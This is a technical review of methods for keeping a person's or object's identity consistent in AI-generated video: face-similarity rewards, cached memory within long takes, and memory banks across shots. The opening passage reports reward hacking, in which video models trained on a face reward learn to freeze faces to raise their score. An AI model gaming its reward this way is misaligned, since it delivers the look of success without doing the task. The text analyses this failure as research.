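Judged by face similarity alone, the version with no penalty is the best of the six, but it is the worst by the other measure. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 lowers similarity by less than 0.03 and cuts the share of frozen videos from 52 to 10 per cent. Neither safeguard works alone, since removing either one leaves more than half of the videos frozen.

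The percentages depend on Gemini's answers alone, and the question was rather leading, since it names "reward hacking" and asks for signs of it. The untrained model had no face reward, so its 7 per cent can't be reward hacking. Presumably the faces in those clips were naturally still, or Gemini made mistakes. The difference between 10 and 58 per cent is large enough to hold even if many of the answers are wrong, but the difference between 7 and 10 per cent isn't.

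Li and colleagues trace such failures to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In their examples, a reward for motion produces flicker and camera shake. Researchers who train on subject consistency have to close similar loopholes. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* uses a reward that covers vehicles in driving videos. A model could most easily avoid inconsistent cars by generating an empty road, so any video without a trackable subject receives a reward of −10.

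Reward hacking is easier to notice when the reward and the test differ. In *DreamVideo-Omni*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a reference-to-video model using a separate network's judgments as the reward, then measured ArcFace similarity. Similarity was 0.301 with a reward weight of 0.1. It fell to 0.223 at 0.5 and to 0.120 at 1, as the videos lost realism and coherent motion. IPRO uses ArcFace for both the reward and the test, so overtraining raised the test score.

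### Is the improvement real?

That overlap is also the most obvious reason to doubt IPRO's numbers. A model trained to raise its ArcFace score might learn to produce features that raise the score but that people don't notice. Shen and colleagues respond with results from a second recogniser, CurricularFace, on which the score rose from 0.581 to 0.699, almost exactly the same gain as on ArcFace. CurricularFace is closely related to ArcFace, so this is a fairly weak check, but given the volunteers' preferences as well, the gain is unlikely to be just a quirk of ArcFace.

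Pinon and colleagues ran a stricter check on their own method, which also relies on ArcFace. They rescored about 30 frames from three videos with two recognisers that the method had not used. The gain was 0.064 with FaceNet512 and 0.078 with SFace, against 0.041 with ArcFace. If the gain had come from peculiarities of ArcFace, it should have been largest with ArcFace. The improvement also remained when they chose the training pictures with FaceNet512 and scored with ArcFace. The sample is tiny, but the same design would suit IPRO well.

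Using a different recogniser doesn't remove the advantage of stillness, because any recogniser will tend to give a higher score to a face that keeps its opening pose. Without scores for real footage of similar movements, it is also unclear how much the score of 0.694 could improve.

A more basic gap in the evidence is that both the reward and the test average over frames, and Shen and colleagues give no scores for the beginning and end of a clip. The average could rise because the face stays right for longer, or because it is slightly better throughout. IPRO probably reduces drift, since an image-to-video clip starts with the right face, but the experiments don't measure how much the likeness declines over the clip.

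The comparison with methods that add identity inputs is weaker still. MoCA and Concat-ID were text-to-video methods, and Shen and colleagues adapted them because they found no competing image-to-video methods to test. We can't tell how well the original developers would have adapted them. The comparison also changes two things at once, since IPRO optimises a face score directly, whereas Concat-ID mainly adds an input. If Concat-ID received a crop of the same tiny face, its small gain is little evidence of how much a sharp portrait would help.

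A fairer experiment would test a model with neither addition, with a portrait, with the reward, and with both. Several systems already combine the two. *MoCha* (2026), which replaces a character in existing footage and is unrelated to MoCA, takes reference images and then trains on an ArcFace reward through the last few denoising steps. To stop the model from pasting in the reference, it adds a loss that compares the generated pixels with the real video. Wei and colleagues' model also takes reference images. Its face similarity for single subjects reached 0.266 with continued ordinary training and 0.301 when the reward was added. Rewards evidently help models with extra identity inputs too.

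### Identity rewards after IPRO

Some later work has tried to reduce the computation this training requires. IPRO must decode every generated video into pixels before ArcFace can score it. *FewStepRL* (2026) found that methods using reward gradients were the two most computationally demanding in its video experiments, because the gradient has to pass through the reward model and the decoder for a long sequence of tokens.

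Wei and colleagues avoid decoding by building their judge from the first eight blocks of a Wan model, which can process noisy latents directly, so it can give feedback at any denoising step. They trained it on about 27,500 videos that people had labelled as matching or not matching a reference. They argue that IPRO gains less because it is restricted to the final steps. But the loss seems slight in their own results, where face similarity was 0.293 with feedback on the last three steps and 0.301 with feedback on all steps. The judge also picked the better of two videos only 72 per cent of the time.

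Other researchers have changed how the reward combines scores. When the reward is an average, a model can get one person wrong and still score well if the others look right. *ID-Crafter* (2025) therefore combines the average similarity across subjects with the lowest similarity. Suppose two people score 0.8 and 0.2. Their average is 0.5, the same as if both had scored 0.5, but weighting the average and the minimum equally gives 0.35 for the uneven pair and 0.5 for the even one. *DreamID-V* (2026), a face-swapping system, similarly gives more weight to the video segments in which identity is hardest to keep. IPRO's reward has no such term, so a brief lapse lowers the reward only slightly.

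Scenes with several people also need a reward that tracks which person is which. Shen and colleagues show examples in which IPRO handles groups better than Concat-ID, but report no scores for them. Identity-GRPO uses a reward for such scenes learned from human feedback, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that the method improved identity consistency by 18.9 per cent.

IPRO covers only faces. Its developers acknowledge that preserving clothing, jewellery and accessories remains an open problem, and a face recogniser's score does not reward it. Other subjects need a different recogniser. *Generating the Wild* (2026) uses a network that tells individual animals apart, and adds its score to the ordinary training loss of an image-to-video model. This method resembles the supervised fine-tuning that did worse than IPRO on faces. It also compares every frame with one reference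 picture, which Shen and colleagues warn against because it encourages copying.

The reward for driving videos uses DINOv3 embeddings of each tracked vehicle, so it needs no specialised recogniser. Training the 10-second version of Wan with it lowered the share of vehicles with an abrupt fault from 0.384 to 0.335, but endpoint drift only from 0.493 to 0.475. This kind of reward could be extended to a coat or a necklace, but DINO is weak at detecting small differences, and the trained model would have the same weakness.

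## How does memory keep a subject stable within one long take?

IPRO trains a model to keep a face consistent within a clip. But in a take that lasts for minutes, an autoregressive model generates the video piece by piece and can attend to only a small part of what it has already made. The subject's likeness therefore depends on which images the model can still attend to and how strongly they influence each new piece.

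### A window and a sink

LongLive, the open model that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined in *The Old Scene Lives in the Cache*, is a typical case. It generates video in chunks of three latent frames, or 0.75 seconds. It turns noise into each chunk in four denoising steps, then runs once more on the finished chunk to add the chunk's keys and values to the KV cache.

Each latent frame has 1,560 tokens, so two minutes of video would fill the cache with almost 750,000. To avoid this, LongLive keeps only two parts of the past. A window holds the latest six latent frames, about 1.5 seconds, and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. An attention sink holds the first three latent frames of the video permanently. With the chunk in progress, that makes 12 latent frames, or 18,720 tokens, however long the video gets.

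The term "attention sink" comes from language models, where attention tends to concentrate on the first few tokens. In *AdaState*, Dalva and Yanardag (2026) measured a similar pattern in Self Forcing, another autoregressive video model. The first frame and the newest finished frame were always among those that received the most attention, while most of the others received smaller, roughly equal shares.

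In a text-to-video model, the sink holds frames that the model generated, so if those frames show the wrong dog, the sink helps preserve it. In image-to-video, the first frame is the user's picture, so a sink could keep the real subject available for the whole take, though only from the side the picture shows.

### Memory also preserves mistakes

Suppose a woman has a scar on her cheek and the model blurs it in one chunk. Once the next chunk repeats the blur, no frame in LongLive's window shows the scar. The sink frames still show it, but the window holds twice as many frames as the sink.

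Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rolling Sink* that errors that grow this way must come through the cache. The prompt stays the same and every chunk starts from the same kind of noise, so the cache is the only input that changes. They see the decline as exposure bias in models trained on five-second clips.

*Packing Input Frame Context in Next-Frame Prediction Models for Video Generation* (Zhang and Agrawala, 2025) describes a dilemma in which a model that relies more on earlier frames preserves details better but also passes on its errors faster. The paper compares two opposite methods on the same base model, HunyuanVideo. One adds noise to the earlier frames so that the model relies on them less, and the other strengthens their influence. The second method had the higher identity score, based on ArcFace (83.4 against 77.9 per cent), but picture clarity also changed more between the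 start and end of its videos (7.35 points against 4.35).

Training on longer videos is another remedy. *LongForcing* (2026) proves that two kinds of long video can match in every short stretch and still differ completely as a whole. A face that changes slowly could therefore pass every five-second check. In this method, a teacher model evaluates 321 frames (about 20 seconds) of the student model's own output at once. The earlier training stages of the method's smaller model use 81 frames. The main gains are in video quality and response to user controls, so the benefit for likeness is uncertain.

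### FramePack

FramePack, the system that Zhang and Agrawala built, fits more of the past into the same space by compressing older frames. If i counts back from the latest frame, starting at 0, then

tokens for frame i = 1,560 / λ^i

With λ = 2, the frames get 1,560, 780, 390 and 195 tokens, and so on. The total never exceeds 3,120, so even an endless history uses no more tokens than two full frames.

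FramePack compresses frames in groups. One version keeps the latest frame in full, reduces the two before it to about 390 tokens in total, and reduces the 16 before those to another 390. This covers 19 latent frames with about 2,340 tokens instead of 29,640.

This kind of compression loses facial detail. Under the simple rule, the tenth frame back has only three tokens, far too few to record what someone looks like. Zhang and Agrawala therefore suggest that image-to-video models keep the user's picture at its full token length, even though it is the oldest frame.

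FramePack can also generate a video's sections in reverse order. For a 30-second video, it can make the last few seconds first, then the few seconds before those, and so on back to the user's picture. Each new section has the user's picture before it and, except for the first section generated, finished footage after it. Errors can still pass from one section to the next, but each section is closer to the user's picture than the one generated before it, whereas in ordinary forward generation each is further away.

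Zhang and Agrawala tested ten versions of FramePack in each of three generation orders. Versions that generated the video forwards had identity scores of 69.1 to 72.2 per cent. Those that made the two ends first and then filled the gap scored 69.1 to 77.9 per cent, and those that worked backwards scored 78.1 to 84.0 per cent. The order evidently mattered more than the details of the compression. Zhang and Agrawala also compared the first and last 15 per cent of each video for clarity, motion, anatomy and match with the prompt, but not for identity, so the identity scores don't show how the faces changed over time.

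A system that works backwards must determine the ending before it makes the beginning, so it can't be used for live video in which the user decides what happens next.

### Custom Forcing stores the user's pictures

In experiments by Ok and colleagues, keeping five photographs of the subject in the cache did not prevent drift. Their October 2026 method, Custom Forcing, keeps the photographs there and changes how strongly the model draws on them. It needs no training and runs on Rolling Forcing, a streaming model built on the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1.

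Before generating the first chunk, the system passes nine pictures through the model and stores their keys and values in the sink. Five are the user's photographs. The other four are copies of one picture that an image generator made of the subject in the opening scene.

The copies keep the scene stable, but they also keep the subject in its opening pose. When the researchers used one photograph and eight copies, 14 per cent of the videos counted as dynamic. With eight photographs and one copy, 74 per cent did, but largely because the scene drifted.

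After each chunk, the system adjusts the strength of the photographs:

1. It decodes the chunk and compares each frame with the five photographs, using DINOv2 embeddings. The average cosine similarity is s.
2. It subtracts s from μ, the average for the video's first three chunks. The result is the drift, b, with a minimum of 0 and a cap of 0.2.
3. It multiplies b by a budget of 300 and divides by the number of photographs. With five photographs, the target strength is 300·b/5 = 60·b.
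4. It moves the current strength 5 per cent of the way to the target: new strength = 0.95·old strength + 0.05·target.

In the next chunk, the model multiplies the photographs' values by this strength without changing the attention weights. A strength of 1 is normal. A mask removes the photographs' backgrounds, and the tokens that show the most of the subject get slightly more than the average strength.

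Drifts of 0.01 and 0.02 are far below the cap, so the formula applies to them directly and gives targets of 0.6 and 1.2. The table also shows how slowly the smoothing lets the strength change from a starting value of 1 if the drift stays constant:

| Drift | Target strength | After 1 chunk | After 20 chunks (15 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
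| 0.05 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 (the cap) | 12.0 | 1.55 | 8.06 |

At a drift of 0.01, the photographs end up with less influence than normal. The target reaches 1, the normal level, when the drift is about 0.017, so the method gives the photographs extra influence only when the loss of likeness is larger than that. The average drift in the tests was 0.022, which gives a target of about 1.3.

The restraint is deliberate. When Ok and colleagues fixed b at 0.05, which set the target at 3, DINO-I rose from 0.635 to 0.651, but the subject grew until it filled the frame and the share of dynamic videos fell from 41 to 28 per cent. With b fixed at 0.2, DINO-I fell to 0.158. The cap is therefore not a real safeguard, because a video that stayed at it for long would degrade severely. In practice, the drift exceeded 0.05 in only 14 per cent of chunks.

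### Away from the generic subject

The second part of Custom Forcing counters the pull towards a generic subject when the prompt says only "a dog". To measure this pull, Ok and colleagues generated each video again from the prompt alone and compared the two subjects. With the photographs at a fixed strength, similarity to the generic subject rose from 0.395 in the first third of a 30-second video to 0.418 in the last, while likeness to the photographs (DINO-I) fell from 0.579 to 0.475. The rise is much smaller than the fall, so the subjects probably changed in other ways too.

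To counter the pull, the model computes each attention output twice, once with the stored pictures (z₊) and once without them (z₋). It then exaggerates the difference:

z = z₊ + 3·(z₊ − z₋)

The final output is one quarter z and three quarters z₊, with a limit on how large z can become. Unless the limit applies, this multiplies the share of attention on the stored pictures by 1 + 0.25·3 = 1.75. That share rises from 20 to 35 per cent for a token on the dog's ear, but only from 1 to 1.75 per cent for a token in the sky, so the background hardly changes.

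With this guidance alone, similarity to the generic subject stayed at about 0.38, and DINO-I in the last third was 0.550, compared with 0.475 without it. Adjusting the strength alone gave a DINO-I of 0.598, and using both gave 0.616. The strength adjustment does the most to stop the decline, while the guidance raises the likeness throughout.

### Two minutes of a dog or a backpack

The tests covered six animals and four objects, with ten prompts for each. Over two minutes, the full method's DINO-I score fell from 0.62 to 0.58, while the score for photographs at a fixed strength fell from 0.58 to 0.42. Both produced almost the same amount of motion.

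Ok and colleagues also compared 30-second videos from several systems. The three image-to-video models (FramePack, its forward-only variant FramePack-F1, and SkyReels-V2) started from the generated picture of the subject in the opening scene. SkyReels-V3, a reference-to-video model with 14 billion parameters, received four of the photographs.

| System | DINO-I, first third | Middle third | Last third |
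|---|---|---|---|
| FramePack | 0.616 | 0.620 | 0.623 |
| FramePack-F1 | 0.534 | 0.418 | 0.392 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 0.552 | 0.393 | 0.307 |
| SkyReels-V3 | 0.693 | 0.620 | 0.564 |
| Photographs in the cache, fixed strength | 0.579 | 0.506 | 0.475 |
| Custom Forcing | 0.619 | 0.626 | 0.616 |

Comparing the two versions of FramePack comes closest to a direct test of generation order. Both use the same base model and started from the same picture, but the forward version lost 0.142 and the backward version lost nothing. The two were trained separately, so generation order may not explain the whole difference.

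FramePack's result is also better than it looks from its rank. DINO-I compares every video with the photographs, which FramePack never received. The generated picture it started from scored only 0.679, and its videos stayed within about 0.06 of that. Custom Forcing received five photographs as well as the generated picture, and averaged 0.635 over the whole video, compared with 0.625 for FramePack. Custom Forcing's clearer advantages are that it takes about a ninth of the time per frame and can stream.

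SkyReels-V3 had the best likeness at the start, but its score then fell by 0.129. It can use the reference photographs only for the first five seconds, after which a second model extends the footage without them. The decline fits the view that losing access to the reference causes drift.

Custom Forcing uses DINOv2 both to correct its strength and to score the results, so its score might reflect tuning to DINOv2 rather than better identity consistency. When Ok and colleagues used ConvNeXt instead to measure drift for the correction, the DINO-I score fell by only 0.001. Thirty volunteers also judged Custom Forcing's subjects closer to the photographs in 60 to 64 per cent of comparisons with each of the fixed-strength version, the two FramePack models and SkyReels-V2. They had no significant preference between Custom Forcing and SkyReels-V3.

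Drift varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. The toy car and the backpack barely drifted even at a fixed strength, while one dog's score fell to 0.055 in the last third. Custom Forcing raised that score to only 0.316. The dog's score was already poor in the opening scene, at 0.460, and because the method measures drift against the first three chunks, a bad start lowers the standard for the rest of the video.

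A single score for the whole subject also misses local changes. If a backpack loses a strap, s may hardly change, and the system has no way to strengthen the strap alone. Ok and colleagues also did not test human faces, and a version for people would probably need to measure drift with a face recogniser.

### When the cache holds on to the old scene

A strong memory can also preserve things that should disappear. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a man with a coffee cup stands in a city street, and 23 seconds into the video the user changes the prompt to an aquarium. The man and his cup should stay and the taxis should go, but the cache stores the man and the taxis in the same frames.

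The researchers tested what keeps the old scene in place, using 32 videos, 20 of which showed people. For each video, they named three objects that should disappear. They then replaced the window, the sink or both with frames of the new scene, which the model had generated from the new prompt with an empty cache. A vision-language model checked for the old objects 6.7 seconds after the change, and ArcFace compared the face with the one in a frame from before the change.

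| Contents of the cache | Videos with all old objects gone (of 32) | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original window and sink | 0 | 0.734 |
| Original window, new sink | 3 | 0.402 |
| New window, original sink | 20 | 0.363 |
| New window and sink | 31 | 0.350 |
| Last original frame of the window, original sink | 0 | 0.730 |
| Echo-Forcing hard cut | 28 | 0.373 |
| Molt Forcing | 30 | 0.587 |

Replacing only the sink removed the old objects from just three videos but reduced likeness nearly as much as replacing everything. The new frames show a different man who fits the same description, so the model gets conflicting evidence about the face. Keeping the original sink is evidently not enough to preserve a person when the recent frames show someone else.

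Shortening the memory to only the sink and the last frame of the window also left the old objects in every video. Recomputing the original frames' keys and values under the new prompt didn't clear them from any video either.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Molt Forcing, separates the man from the street. The system first generates one chunk of the new scene with an empty cache and uses that chunk as a temporary sink. For the first chunk after the change, a mask limits the old window to tokens inside the man's outline. The resulting chunk shows him in front of the aquarium and becomes the new sink, but the system replaces its tokens for his body with those from the original sink, which stay in the cache for the rest of the video.

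With an untrimmed mask, face similarity reached 0.617, but patches of the old background remained in some videos. Trimming the mask's outline removed the patches but lowered face similarity to 0.587.

Echo-Forcing, the main rival, cleared almost as many videos by discarding nearly all of the old cache. Its faces were much further from the original, especially at first. The difference between the two methods shrank with time:

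| Time after the change | Molt Forcing's lead in face similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 seconds | 0.214 | 0.137 to 0.307 |
| 15.7 seconds | 0.137 | 0.059 to 0.230 |
| 60 seconds | 0.113 | −0.004 to 0.234 |

At 60 seconds, Molt Forcing scored 0.496 and Echo-Forcing 0.384. The interval for this difference includes zero, so the study does not establish an advantage, although Molt Forcing led in eight of the ten pairs of scenes with people. Videos with no change of scene scored 0.613 at the same point, so a good part of the decline happens even when the cache stays intact. Some of that decline may come from changes of pose.

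The result reverses when the comparison starts just after the cut. When each video was compared with its own face at 0.7 seconds, Echo-Forcing was steadier by 0.204. It replaced the man with a new one and then preserved the new one well, so the video was consistent over time but did not keep the original identity.

These results come from one model, with one subject and one change of scene per video. ArcFace can also miss distortion in a face. On inspection, both videos of a chef had an abnormal face shape despite similar identity scores.

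### Anchors that change with the video

A fixed sink can limit movement in a video even when the prompt stays the same. Dalva and Yanardag argue that a clean, unchanging first frame attracts so much attention that it locks the camera and layout in place. Their system, AdaState, replaces that frame with one that never appears in the video. The model regenerates this hidden frame with every chunk, using the previous hidden frame and the current footage, so it can follow the scene.

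They compared 30-second videos from 128 prompts that called for movement, using VBench's frame-to-frame measure of subject consistency:

| Method | What it keeps from the past | Subject consistency | Share of dynamic videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Forcing | Fixed first frames | 0.991 | 4% |
| LongLive | Fixed first frames | 0.983 | 37% |
| Rolling Sink | Early chunks, in rotation | 0.977 | 40% |
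| MemRoPE | Fixed first frames and running averages | 0.974 | 72% |
| AdaState | A hidden frame, renewed with each chunk | 0.959 | 92% |

The ranking for consistency is the exact reverse of the ranking for motion. Rolling Forcing has a near-perfect consistency score, but almost nothing moves in its videos. When Dalva and Yanardag put a fixed first frame back beside AdaState's hidden one, the share of five-second videos that were dynamic fell from 69 to 57 per cent, which supports their explanation.

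Because AdaState makes hidden frames from earlier hidden frames, errors can accumulate, and the cache no longer contains an untouched original to correct them. For a user's photograph, the added freedom doesn't seem worth that risk unless the system also stores the photograph elsewhere.

Kim, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MemRoPE*, keep the first frames and add two running averages of everything that has left the window. For each key k that leaves, the average m becomes

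m = (1 − α)·m + α·k

and the values follow the same rule. With α = 0.01, the average changes slowly and reflects the long run. With α = 0.1, it follows recent events. The averages never grow, but they blur what they store. A plait that appears in a single frame enters the long-term average with a weight of 1 per cent.

With added memory on a LongLive base, subject consistency barely changed over time, at 97.5 per cent at 30 seconds, 97.5 at two minutes and 97.4 at four minutes. But Self Forcing's scores were just as steady without added memory, at 95.5, 95.4 and 95.8 per cent, even though Kim and colleagues found that its subjects could be unrecognisable by the end of two minutes. The measure evidently can't detect the failure that the memory is meant to prevent.

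The user study is more informative. Thirty people compared two-minute videos, and 70 per cent of the answers favoured MemRoPE over plain LongLive for keeping the subject consistent. The videos were generated from text prompts, so there was no real subject to compare them with.

Rolling Sink reuses chunks that the model generated within its training length, before many errors had built up. Its cache holds five of these early chunks and one recent chunk. The system moves through the early chunks forwards and then backwards, so the old material keeps changing without a sudden jump. In five-minute videos, Li and colleagues report subject consistency of 98.0 per cent, against 96.7 for MemRoPE and 94.2 for the Self Forcing base. They used only ten prompts for each measure, and they too compared frames with one another.

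The early store preserves the subject's original appearance, including features that should change. If a vase breaks after a minute, every stored chunk still shows it whole. Li and colleagues leave such irreversible events as an open problem.

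## How does memory carry a subject from one shot to the next?

A subject rarely leaves the picture for long in a single take, but in a film with cuts, a character may be absent for several shots and then return in different clothes, at night or seen from behind. By then the latest frames show other people or an empty room, so a model that relies on recent frames has no image of the character to copy.

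A cut also removes a constraint that helps keep a face consistent within a take, where the face can change only slightly from one frame to the next without looking like a glitch. After a cut, everything in the picture may change at once, and the model has to distinguish the changes the story calls for from mistakes.

In image-to-video generation, each shot starts from its own first frame. If the character isn't in that frame, the model has to generate her appearance without a reference when she enters. A memory can supply her appearance for the first frame or pass it to the video model separately.

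### Store, retrieve, condition, update

Most systems with a memory bank, a store of images or features of the subjects, repeat the same four steps. Suppose a story has three shots. In the first, Mira, who has short grey hair and a mole on her chin, is wearing a green coat and locking her front door. The second shows an empty station platform. In the third, Mira walks along a beach at dusk in a yellow raincoat.

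1. **Store.** The system saves a picture of Mira or features computed from one, often with a label such as "Mira, about 60, short grey hair, green coat".
2. **Retrieve.** The platform shot needs nobody, so Mira's entry stays unused. The script for the beach shot may mention "Mira" or only "the woman", and the system has to find the right entry.
3. **Condition.** The generator receives the stored picture along with the new prompt. It should take the face and hair from the picture, and the dusk, the pose and the raincoat from the prompt.
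4. **Update.** The system adds Mira in her raincoat. It should also keep the version with the green coat, because she may change back.

### VideoMemory

*VideoMemory* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses separate banks for characters, props and backgrounds. Each entry has a name, a short description and a reference picture. A language model divides the script into shots, describes what each shot needs, and compares those descriptions with the stored ones. It matches by meaning, so "middle-aged" can match "about 45".

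If nothing matches, an image generator makes a new reference picture from the new description and any earlier pictures of the same subject, so a picture of a character at 60 can build on one of her at 20. For Mira, the system would find no entry with a yellow raincoat, so it would make one from the green-coat picture and keep both. The system then combines the retrieved pictures into the first frame of the shot, and the image-to-video version of Wan2.2 animates that frame.

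The algorithm Zhou and colleagues published adds only these reference pictures to the bank, and it adds them before generating the shot, although they describe the bank as changing after each shot. The finished footage never enters the bank, so if Mira's face drifts during one clip, the error doesn't carry over to the next. But the bank can't prevent drift within a clip, because the video model receives only the first frame.

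The benchmark has 54 short stories of 4, 8 or 12 shots. A third repeat the same character, a third the same prop and a third the same background, while everything else changes. The score takes the middle frame of each shot and compares the face, the prop or the whole frame with the first shot, using DINOv2 embeddings.

| Method | Character, 4 shots | Character, 8 shots | Character, 12 shots | Prop, average | Background, average |
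|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMemory | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| VGoT | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| StoryDiffusion | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| IC-LoRA | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

These three baselines also make a still for each shot and animate it with the same Wan model. Two others, EchoShot and plain Wan2.2, generate all the shots in one pass. In four-shot stories, EchoShot scored 0.45 for characters and Wan2.2 scored 0.34. Neither could produce the longest stories.

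VideoMemory's lead is much larger for backgrounds than for characters. Some of the lead could come from its image generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, which the baselines don't use. But when the researchers removed the memory banks, character consistency in eight-shot stories fell from 0.65 to 0.51, below the scores of VGoT and StoryDiffusion. Prop consistency fell from 0.50 to 0.43 and background consistency from 0.72 to 0.28. The memory therefore seems to matter more than the generator. In a user study with five people, VideoMemory won 88 to 96 per cent of the comparisons on character consistency, depending on the baseline.

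The score doesn't use a face recogniser, and a single frame from the middle of each shot can't reveal drift within it.

### Google's work on long videos

Google Research's September 2026 post, *Automating coherent long-form video generation*, covers four papers on keeping long videos consistent. One describes Co-Director, a multi-agent system that Google developed partly because small errors in a script can grow into identity drift by the final frame. Two of the others, A2RD and CANVAS, deal most directly with memory.

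*A2RD* (Do, Song and colleagues, 2026) stores text, frames and finished clips in its memory. The text records what each subject looks like, how its appearance has changed and where it stands in the scene. For each new segment, the system retrieves the relevant records, generates the footage, checks it and updates the memory. To check the footage, a multimodal language model rates each new frame on eight criteria and each clip on up to ten, including whether the characters match earlier segments. The system edits or regenerates weak results and keeps the highest-rated version.

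A2RD also has a way to handle subjects who are missing from a segment's first frame. When the story is about to move to a new place, the system can make the segment's last frame from stored pictures, and the video model then fills in the footage between the two frames. If the last frame shows Mira on the beach, the model can take her appearance from that frame instead of making it up.

Do and colleagues built a benchmark, LVBench-C, in which the main subjects or places disappear for at least ten segments, or about 75 seconds in these tests, and then return, sometimes changed. They tested A2RD, VideoMemory and several simpler methods on 20 stories of each length, all with Google's Veo 3.1 as the video model:

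| Method | Character consistency, 3 minutes | Character consistency, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Each segment from its text alone | 0.312 | 0.310 |
| Each segment continues from the last frame | 0.352 | 0.331 |
| Each end frame made from all earlier end frames | 0.364 | 0.379 |
| VideoMemory | 0.369 | 0.370 |
| A2RD | 0.426 | 0.440 |

After long absences, VideoMemory did no better than a simple method that passes all the earlier end frames to an image generator, even though this is where a memory bank should help most. Some of the stories change a character's appearance on purpose, so even a perfect video might not score close to 1.

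A2RD's lead partly reflects extra computation, since it generates up to six images and six clips for each segment. In a separate test on one-minute videos of a single scene, Do and colleagues gave VideoMemory the same number of attempts. VideoMemory's average consistency rose from 0.65 to 0.71, still below A2RD's 0.78.

### Memento

VideoMemory and A2RD add an external memory to an existing video model. In *Memento*, Wei, Ji and colleagues (2026) instead train the video model itself, a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2, to use a memory. They argue that ordinary training rewards a plausible next shot, which often depends more on the recent layout than on a face from a minute ago. A memory trained this way may therefore lose the details that identify the subject.

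Memento's memory holds a fixed number of compressed image features. After each shot, the system pools the old memory with features from the new footage, and two sets of trained queries select what to keep. A summary of the whole story guides the story queries, and the caption of the coming shot guides the shot queries:

new memory = [the K best matches for the story; the K best matches for the coming shot]

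Before the platform shot, nothing leads the shot queries to select Mira's face, but the story queries should select it because the summary mentions her. If neither set selects her features, Memento loses them permanently because it has no larger archive to recover them from.

During training, the model also has to restore a noisy picture of the subject using only the memory and the story summary:

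total loss = next-shot loss + 0.5 · reconstruction loss

If the memory has lost Mira's mole, the model can't place it reliably, and the loss rises. The target pictures are the two frames in which the main subject appears largest. Wei and colleagues also had their captioning model use the same phrase for a subject every time, never "he" or "she", so that it is always clear who is meant. They trained on about 20,000 clips from films, documentaries and animations.

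The finished model doesn't need the reconstruction step. When a new shot continues the same scene, the model also receives the previous shot's last frame, as in image-to-video. When the scene changes, it uses the text and the memory.

The tests follow the protocol of ST-Bench, a set of multi-shot stories introduced with StoryMem, an earlier system that stores selected keyframes. The ablation starts from a baseline with the same subject scores as StoryMem and adds one component at a time:

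| Method | Between shots | Within a shot | Between scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoryDiffusion with Wan2.2 | 0.553 | 0.845 | 0.673 |
| HoloCine | 0.579 | 0.813 | 0.659 |
| StoryMem, and the ablation baseline | 0.661 | 0.815 | 0.669 |
| Baseline plus trained queries | 0.723 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Plus reconstruction | 0.749 | 0.724 | 0.708 |
| Plus separate story and shot memories (Memento) | 0.734 | 0.858 | 0.727 |

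The evidence for reconstruction, the method's central idea, is mixed. Adding reconstruction raised consistency between shots by 0.026 but lowered it within shots by 0.037 and between scenes by 0.010. The trained queries raised consistency between shots more, by 0.062. Separating the two memories then more than made up the loss within shots. The researchers didn't test separate memories without reconstruction, so it is unclear how much the final system needs it.

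The between-scene score also doesn't track a subject who leaves and later returns. It summarises each scene as a whole and compares neighbouring scenes. If each shot in Mira's video were a scene, the score would compare the front door with the platform and the platform with the beach, but never the front door with the beach, the two scenes that show her. Similar scenery could also raise the score.

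Ten people compared videos of 30 stories. For consistency across shots, they preferred Memento to StoryMem in 57.3 per cent of comparisons and to HoloCine in 69.0 per cent, with ties counted separately.

### Identity-aware memory without training

*Advancing Narrative Long Video Generation via Training-Free Identity-Aware Memory* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IAMFlow, a system that gives each person a permanent number. It adds this numbering to an existing autoregressive model, MemFlow, without further training. A language model lists the people in each new prompt, along with their visible attributes, and links them to earlier entries, so "young man", "the protagonist" and "he" can all lead to the same number.

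As it generates a video, IAMFlow saves one frame from each chunk, along with the frame's KV cache and the ID numbers of the people it is meant to show. It chooses the frame by a score that is 70 per cent how well the frame matches the words for those people in the model's own attention keys and 30 per cent a vision-language model's rating. When the prompt changes, IAMFlow retrieves saved frames until they cover everyone the new prompt mentions or it reaches its memory limit.

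The benchmark has 324 one-minute scripts, each with six successive prompts. People come and go, but the setting stays the same and there are no cuts, so it tests whether a person's identity stays consistent after an absence but not after a change of scene. IAMFlow scored 75.73 overall, compared with 73.17 for LongLive and 72.88 for plain MemFlow.

IAMFlow scored 91.25, LongLive 89.97 and MemFlow 89.71 on the measure meant for people who leave and return. The differences are small, and the measure also counts people who appear in successive segments without leaving. The researchers don't describe cropping the frames to the person, so the unchanging background may raise all three scores.

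*EM-Vid* (2026) applies a similar idea to videos with several shots. It selects frames from earlier shots as memory, and each new shot can use only the parts relevant to its prompt. This also reduces the computation spent on attention.

### Supplying the same pictures to every shot

A user who already has good pictures of a person can supply them for every shot, without a memory bank. In *WildActor*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model to use reference images of the face and body from several angles. They also introduced Actor-Bench, which covers 75 people, with front, side and back views of each.

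One part of Actor-Bench uses three consecutive prompts that form a story. ArcFace compares each generated face with the reference picture from the most similar angle, which reduces the effect of pose on the score. Gemini 3 Pro judges frame by frame whether the person's body matches the reference from the closest view.

| Method | Face similarity | Body consistency |
|---|---|---|
| First clip from text, later clips continue from the last frame | 0.320 | 0.450 |
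| An edited still of the person starts each clip | 0.521 | 0.720 |
| References available in every clip (WildActor) | 0.548 | 0.925 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the first method's low score to drift, but its first clip was generated from text alone, so it probably showed the wrong person from the start.

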